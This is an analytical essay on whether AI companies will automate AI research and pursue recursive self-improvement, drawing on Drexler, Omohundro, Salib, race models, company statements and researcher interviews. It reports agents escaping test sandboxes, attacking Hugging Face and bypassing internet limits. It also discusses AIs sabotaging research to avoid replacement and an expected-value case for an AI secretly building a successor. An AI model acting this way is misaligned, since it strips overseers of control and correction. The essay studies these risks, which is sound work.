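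2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate those parts too.

In this picture, one tool might search for better network designs while another prepares training data and a third tests the results. None of them modifies itself, but together they produce better AI, including better versions of the tools. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler called this "something like recursive improvement", but without an agent striving to become more intelligent.

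He gave two main reasons why the self-rewriting agent was unlikely to come first. Such an agent would have to do everything that a research organisation does, and putting all that work inside one agent doesn't make it any simpler. Second, before any system could improve itself without help, its less capable predecessors would be useful for particular jobs in AI development. Developers would use them for those jobs straight away, and would have little reason to build the whole process into one system.

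The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise, that AI can automate all human tasks, already assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever choose research problems well would not accept it. Drexler did not claim to know how fast or in what order the automation would happen, and he expected people to supply the fundamental new ideas "for some time to come".

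Drexler also expected more specialised tools than the industry has built. A single general model, GPT-5.3-Codex, debugged a training run, analysed user data and helped manage the computers that served it to users. But the rest of his account fits this case well. He predicted that developers would pool the experience of many copies of a system to build an upgraded version, which is close to what OpenAI's staff did with the session logs.

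His account also explains how a company could automate most of its research without planning to. Each tool can be worth adopting because it saves somebody a few hours, so no manager has to approve automating the research as a whole. This would be an emergent strategy in Mintzberg's sense. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it is the same whether developers built the AI for their researchers or for online shops.

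### Did the companies intend it from the start?

OpenAI had already announced its goal of building an automated AI researcher when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so the model's help with its own development was not an unexpected result of unrelated work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told *Time* in early 2026 that the wealthiest companies in the world "are trying to fully automate AI R&D" (quoted in Transformer).

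The intention predates the coding agents. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was meant to make AI safer, but a system that could do alignment research would have many of the skills needed to make AI more capable. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. If so, OpenAI never fully acted on its official goal of automating alignment research.

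In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, including AI conducting AI research. This shows that OpenAI foresaw the capability, but not that it wanted it. A company can track how well its models do AI research because it fears the capability, hopes for it, or both.

The case that the capability was a by-product is stronger for the earlier tools. Copilot was useful to any programmer, and GPT-3's ability to write programs had come from training on text. OpenAI also wrote that Codex "started as a focus on being the best coding agent", and much of its announcement covered websites, presentations and two video games that the model had built. But companies write product announcements to attract customers, so OpenAI would probably have emphasised these things even if its leaders mainly wanted a tool for their own researchers.

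OpenAI's internal documents could settle the question, but the relevant ones aren't public. The original budget request for Codex would show what its backers promised in return for the money. The list of tasks used to train each version would show whether OpenAI put effort into skills that few customers need, such as diagnosing a failed training run. Records of who got computing power when it was short would be even better evidence. If OpenAI repeatedly made paying customers wait so that its own research agents could keep running, then automating research was a goal in practice, whatever OpenAI announced.

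AI-assisted research probably began as a by-product and became an aim once it looked achievable, though this is a rough guess based on dates in the public record.

### An AI that improves itself for its own ends

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal would give a sufficiently advanced AI a reason to improve itself. Better planning would help a chess program win more games, and it would also help a program with a quite different goal. A change to a program's own software would affect everything it did afterwards, so the benefits could be very large. On this view, developers wouldn't need to ask for RSI, because the system would pursue it as a means to whatever they had asked for.

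The argument works only if the AI chooses its actions by their effect on some goal, and that goal is open-ended enough for extra ability to be worth having. The AI must also be able to make the improvement, and the improved version must still pursue the original goal, since otherwise the AI would gain nothing by creating it.

Drexler disputed the need for open-ended goals. If developers reward a translation system for accuracy and speed, its task ends with each document, and it gains nothing by acquiring new abilities for later. He argued that this is true no matter how intelligent the system is.

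Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, attacked the premise about keeping the goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, pointed out that people worry about creating AI more capable than themselves because it might not share their goals. An AI that is considering a more capable successor should have the same worry. (He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave.)

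Salib thinks an AI that tried to avoid this problem by copying its goal into its successor would often fail. Suppose developers reward an AI in training for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because that is how it earned its rewards. It trains a successor with the same rewards, and the successor finds that casting clips in moulds is quicker. The successor makes more paper clips, but it has no interest in bending metal and may take the metal for itself. The first AI can copy the rule for giving rewards, but what it learned to value is spread across billions of numbers that nobody yet knows how to read.

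Researchers have found this kind of mismatch in simple systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a successor with its own goals.

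| Order of abilities | What the AI would do | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improve itself, then pause when it recognises the risk | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improve itself without a pause | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Wait until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Wait until it can do both | Low |
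| Alignment before the other two | Improve itself as soon as it can | High |

He thinks recognising the risk is easiest and alignment is hardest, so an AI would probably stop improving itself at about human level until it had solved alignment. Scenarios in which an AI solves alignment early look dangerous, but he argues they are likely only if alignment is easier than it seems, and then people should be able to solve it too.

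### Where the refusal argument fails

Salib gives an AI a reason for caution, but a cautious AI might still take the gamble. Let S be the value, by the AI's own standards, of staying as it is. Let G be the value of a successor that shares its goal, L the value of one that doesn't, and p the chance that the goal survives. The AI should go ahead if

p × G + (1 − p) × L > S.

With invented values of S = 100, G = 1,000 and L = 0, a chance of just over 10% is enough. If a successor with the wrong goal would do things the AI strongly opposes, so that L = −500, the chance has to be above 40%.

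The value of staying the same could also be very low. Salib notes that developers tend to stop running old models when they have better ones, and concludes that AIs might sabotage human research to prevent this. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose by trying to create its own successor first. If S falls to 10 and L is 0, a 1% chance is enough to break even.

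An AI could also improve itself in ways that put its goals at less risk. It could leave the underlying model alone and write itself better tools or a better memory, as systems that rewrite their own harnesses do. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement. Weco's mixed results with stronger models suggest that these methods may have limited potential.

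Salib's hope that AIs would jointly resist improvement also faces a commercial difficulty. He suggests they might cooperate better than people do, for instance by showing each other their code. But a developer would see a coding agent that refused to work on AI software as defective, and would probably retrain it or sell a different one.

None of this makes Omohundro's prediction likely in the near future. An AI acting on its own would need enough computing power to train a successor, and would have to get it without its developer noticing. The systems that have contributed to AI research so far did so because people told them to. Salib's argument excludes tools that people use to improve AI, which he calls "a serious danger". Even if he is right that AIs would refuse to improve themselves, people using such tools could still produce the capability as a by-product.

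### What would still take a decision

Official goals matter fairly little for AI-assisted research. A start-up that makes translation software and has never mentioned RSI can buy a coding agent and use it to train its next model faster. Fully autonomous RSI would also require people to stop choosing the problems, judging the results and deciding what to build.

The ability to choose good problems might itself arrive as a by-product. Drug companies would pay for an agent that proposes worthwhile experiments, and some of that skill might carry over to AI research. Somebody would still have to decide to let the agent use scarce computing power on its own ideas when researchers had ideas waiting.

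People could also gradually stop judging results themselves. Suppose five reviewers each check 20 changes a day, and the agents' output grows from 100 to 1,000 changes a day. The company could hire 45 more reviewers, slow the agents down, or have another AI check most of the changes. Using another AI would be cheapest, and the manager who approved it might see it as a staffing decision.

Drexler expected people to keep making the largest decisions. Competition may force a company to automate choices that must be made in milliseconds, but strategic decisions leave time for thought, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people excellent options. This argument is persuasive for a frontier training run, which costs so much that a senior manager would normally have to approve it. A system could start one without asking only if somebody had given it the budget and the access.

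The argument is less persuasive for the thousands of smaller choices that lead up to the run. Drexler himself thought that basic AI research needed little human guidance, and that a person short of time could scan a list of options and make "a quick, gut choice". A researcher who approves 200 proposed experiments in a morning is still formally choosing them, so the number of human approvals could stay high long after the AI had begun to set the direction of the research.

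## Would developers who could build it choose not to?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thought that if an intelligence explosion never happened, the most likely reason would be that someone did not want it. He argued that people will eventually create AI more intelligent than themselves, and that this AI will create something more intelligent still, unless a "defeater" stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Defeaters would include a nuclear war, a general reluctance to build such AI, or a government that prevented it by legal, financial or military means. He also allowed that advanced AI might decline to create its successors, as Salib later argued in more detail.

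Chalmers thought it "far from obvious" that any of this would happen. Prevention would have to last a long time, because he allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each step after that. He expected financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers towards ignoring any constraint that slowed them down. Cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, agreed in a discussion with him that their government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. This one conversation is better evidence of how officers reason than of what a government would do.

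Restraint also has to be nearly universal. Suppose five companies could each build a fully autonomous research system, and each has a 90% chance of holding back in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is about 59% over one year (0.9⁵) and about 0.5% over ten. In practice, companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. If one went ahead, the other four could follow, while an agreement they could all verify might restrain all five. How the companies respond to one another may therefore matter more than how cautious each one is.

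### Refusing, delaying and supervising

A developer that refuses RSI gives up the goal and sticks to that decision even if its competitors go ahead. One that delays only postpones the goal until a certain date or until some condition is met. It can also keep automating its research while people choose the experiments and approve the results. This counts as refusing fully autonomous RSI only if the developer rules out ever removing those people.

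The clearest refusal so far came from Yudkowsky, who set out to build a seed AI and later campaigned for an international halt. But his institute was nowhere near building one, so he gave up much less than a company with a working research agent would. None of the large developers has refused. Suleyman's promise of limits at Microsoft sounds the most like a refusal, but it doesn't rule out automated research.

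### What the companies have promised

According to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news article that relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that if and when Claude could technically build frontier models without meaningful supervision, the company did not expect to be able to let it do so safely. This matters because most promises of supervision are about systems that could not manage without people anyway, while Anthropic was writing about a time when Claude could do the work alone.

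Anthropic's statement is still a forecast, not a promise. Anthropic said what it expected to be able to do safely, so it could change its mind about the safety and go ahead without having misled anyone. It would also have to decide what counts as meaningful supervision.

In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had failed in the past to identify significant accelerations in its own development before they happened, and that it might fail again. This weakens any plan to stop once development reaches a certain speed, because the company has to notice that it is approaching that speed.

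OpenAI's conditions for going ahead were human control and informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks. The Los Angeles Times article also quotes OpenAI's warning that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". The conditions are sensible, but in the quoted passages OpenAI did not say who would make the democratic choice or how anyone would test whether people were still in control. It also kept its target of an automated researcher by March 2028. A company that meant to wait for a public decision might be expected to say what it would do if the public had not decided by then.

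### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their work even though this set them back. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, until 28 August. Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

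OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the pause covered training and testing of the company's most capable models, and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", which means running trained models with access to tools. The pause on tool use bears most directly on RSI, because an agent needs tools to edit code and run experiments for research. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

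By contrast, OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not necessarily slow its research, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still let its own staff use it.

These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped while its rivals carried on. But it was responding to an immediate danger for which it would take much of the blame. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. If automated research went badly wrong, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and perhaps not for years. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused to improve security, and neither announced that it was reconsidering whether to automate its research. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will delay for a few weeks after a scare, but weak evidence that it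 would give up a lead.

### Calls to slow down

In 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) counted 1,224 signatures by August, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that their companies "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

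It is unusual for so many people in an industry to ask for a way to slow it down, but the signatories wanted one for later use and did not commit themselves or their employers to slowing down now. Amodei went a little further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, which he took to mean that Anthropic would not pace its development alone.

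Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is an awkward rule for RSI, because companies have the most reason to take risks when the race is close.

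In its June essay, Anthropic said it sees little point in stopping alone, because a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the wider discussion the company wants. It said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if the other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. This would be hard to arrange. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and any developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic said earlier arms-control agreements took decades to build the necessary mechanisms and trust, and that there is not that much time now.

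The argument is partly right. If one of several equally advanced companies stopped for six months, the others would continue, and the world might gain very little time. But every company can make this argument, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. Anthropic's offer doesn't require it to give up anything until somebody invents a reliable way to check, so the best evidence of its sincerity would be how much it spends on inventing one. It said it would do research on this.

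Anthropic's commercial plans point away from slowing down. Its draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The article adds that safety work received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. Some safety research needs little computing power, so the low share doesn't prove indifference, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to let safety catch up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, by Saini and Wang, described the release as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI. Amodei did not break his word, because he had asked for everyone to slow down together, but his appeal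 had no visible effect on Anthropic's schedule.

Saini and Wang also report that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year, and gave safety as a reason. He called even a 10% risk that AI would cause human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". The delay is limited evidence that OpenAI would hold back its research. Putting off a share sale can be expensive, so the concern may be sincere, but other companies were delaying theirs because of unsettled markets, and a company can postpone a share sale without postponing any research.

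Shareholders may be less of an obstacle to holding back than they seem, at least at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of share will leave the founders largely in control indefinitely. If the founders decided to hold back, investors could sell their shares but could not easily vote them out. The harder constraint is Anthropic's apparent belief that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build recursive self-improvement, which could make the founders feel unable to stop even with complete control of the company.

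### A race between two teams, or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how cautious teams would be in such a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

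A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all teams have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

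s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team cut s by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 51%. This would add 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to its expected payoff, but the higher risk of disaster would subtract 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the team has no reason to cut further. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. No team wants a disaster, and every team would be better off if all of them were more careful.

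| Situation, with µ = 1 | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, each team knows its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Full enmity, everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5), nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for a verified pause, because verification requires companies to reveal a good deal about their work. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also hinder the trust that an agreement needs. Openness may therefore be worth the risk if it leads to an agreement, but may make the race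 more dangerous if it doesn't.

Nobody has measured µ or e, so the percentages are not estimates for real companies. Teams in the model also can't stay out of the race, so it can't show whether developers would refuse to join one. It does show that sincere concern about disaster is not enough to make teams cautious. Every team considers no outcome worse than a disaster, yet with five hostile teams, each still gives up four-fifths of its safety.

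The risk depends heavily on µ. If µ is 5, differences in capability matter much more than what a team could gain by skipping precautions. Even five hostile teams then take full precautions if nobody knows any team's capability, though the risk is still about 17% if each team knows its own and about 39% if everyone knows every team's. For RSI, much would depend on how far a company could get ahead by removing people from its research.

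### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with people who might one day have to make such choices. The team invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and how dangerous they would be.

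Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would speed up all the other risks and leave less time to deal with them. Of the 21 who gave a clear view on how close it was, 12 expected present trends to continue until AI could match human researchers, while others thought AI would first need a breakthrough in something like creativity or judgement. People at the companies mostly saw a clear path, and academics were more doubtful. Sixteen of the 25 expressed some scepticism that the improvements would compound into explosive growth.

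We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general think. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the participants came through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People worried about the subject were probably more likely to accept. One author did the main analysis alone, and Claude sorted the responses for the charts, so another team might have counted some answers differently.

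The study is more useful as evidence that people can be seriously worried about automating AI research while working for the companies doing it. Field and colleagues did not ask participants whether they would refuse to build a system that automates AI research. Someone might think such a system is dangerous and still want to build it because they believe others would be less careful.

Participants were split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Some thought that a precise threshold would miss the real danger and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. One participant warned that drawing a line too early could prevent useful work, and drawing it too late would be useless. The interviewers also asked some participants about a statement that AI scientists had agreed on in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without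 explicit human approval". Developers could comply with this limit and still build self-improving AI, because it only requires human approval, which could be a formality.

Almost all of them favoured more transparency. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on deployment, ten expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and only four expected a public release. The ten thought a company would not want to help its competitors, or would get more from scarce computing power by using it for its own research. Those who expected a release mainly cited companies' need for money. If the ten are right, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer was holding back from recursive self-improvement.

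### When people become the bottleneck

For now, the large developers are pursuing automated research with people in charge, and delaying parts of it when something goes wrong. A company gives up little by supervising the research as long as people still choose better experiments than AI does, because removing them would make the research worse. Field describes a later phase in which results improve when people step back. A company that kept a promise of human supervision would then have to accept worse results.

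Suppose an experiment takes 18 days of work by AI agents and 2 days of human review. Dropping the review would shorten each experiment from 20 days to 18 and make research about 11% faster, which is a modest gain for a large risk. But if better agents cut their part of the work to 2 days, dropping the review would shorten the experiment from 4 days to 2. A rival without reviewers would then be twice as fast, even though the review takes no longer than before. In the race model, µ would have fallen.

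Anthropic has already run into a mild version of this. It reported in June that human review of code had become a bottleneck. One academic whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once AI could run the whole research cycle, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". In 2010, Chalmers considered a similar arrangement in which people would build AI that answered questions and carried out tasks but had no goals or independence of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step, but "likely to be unstable in the long run".
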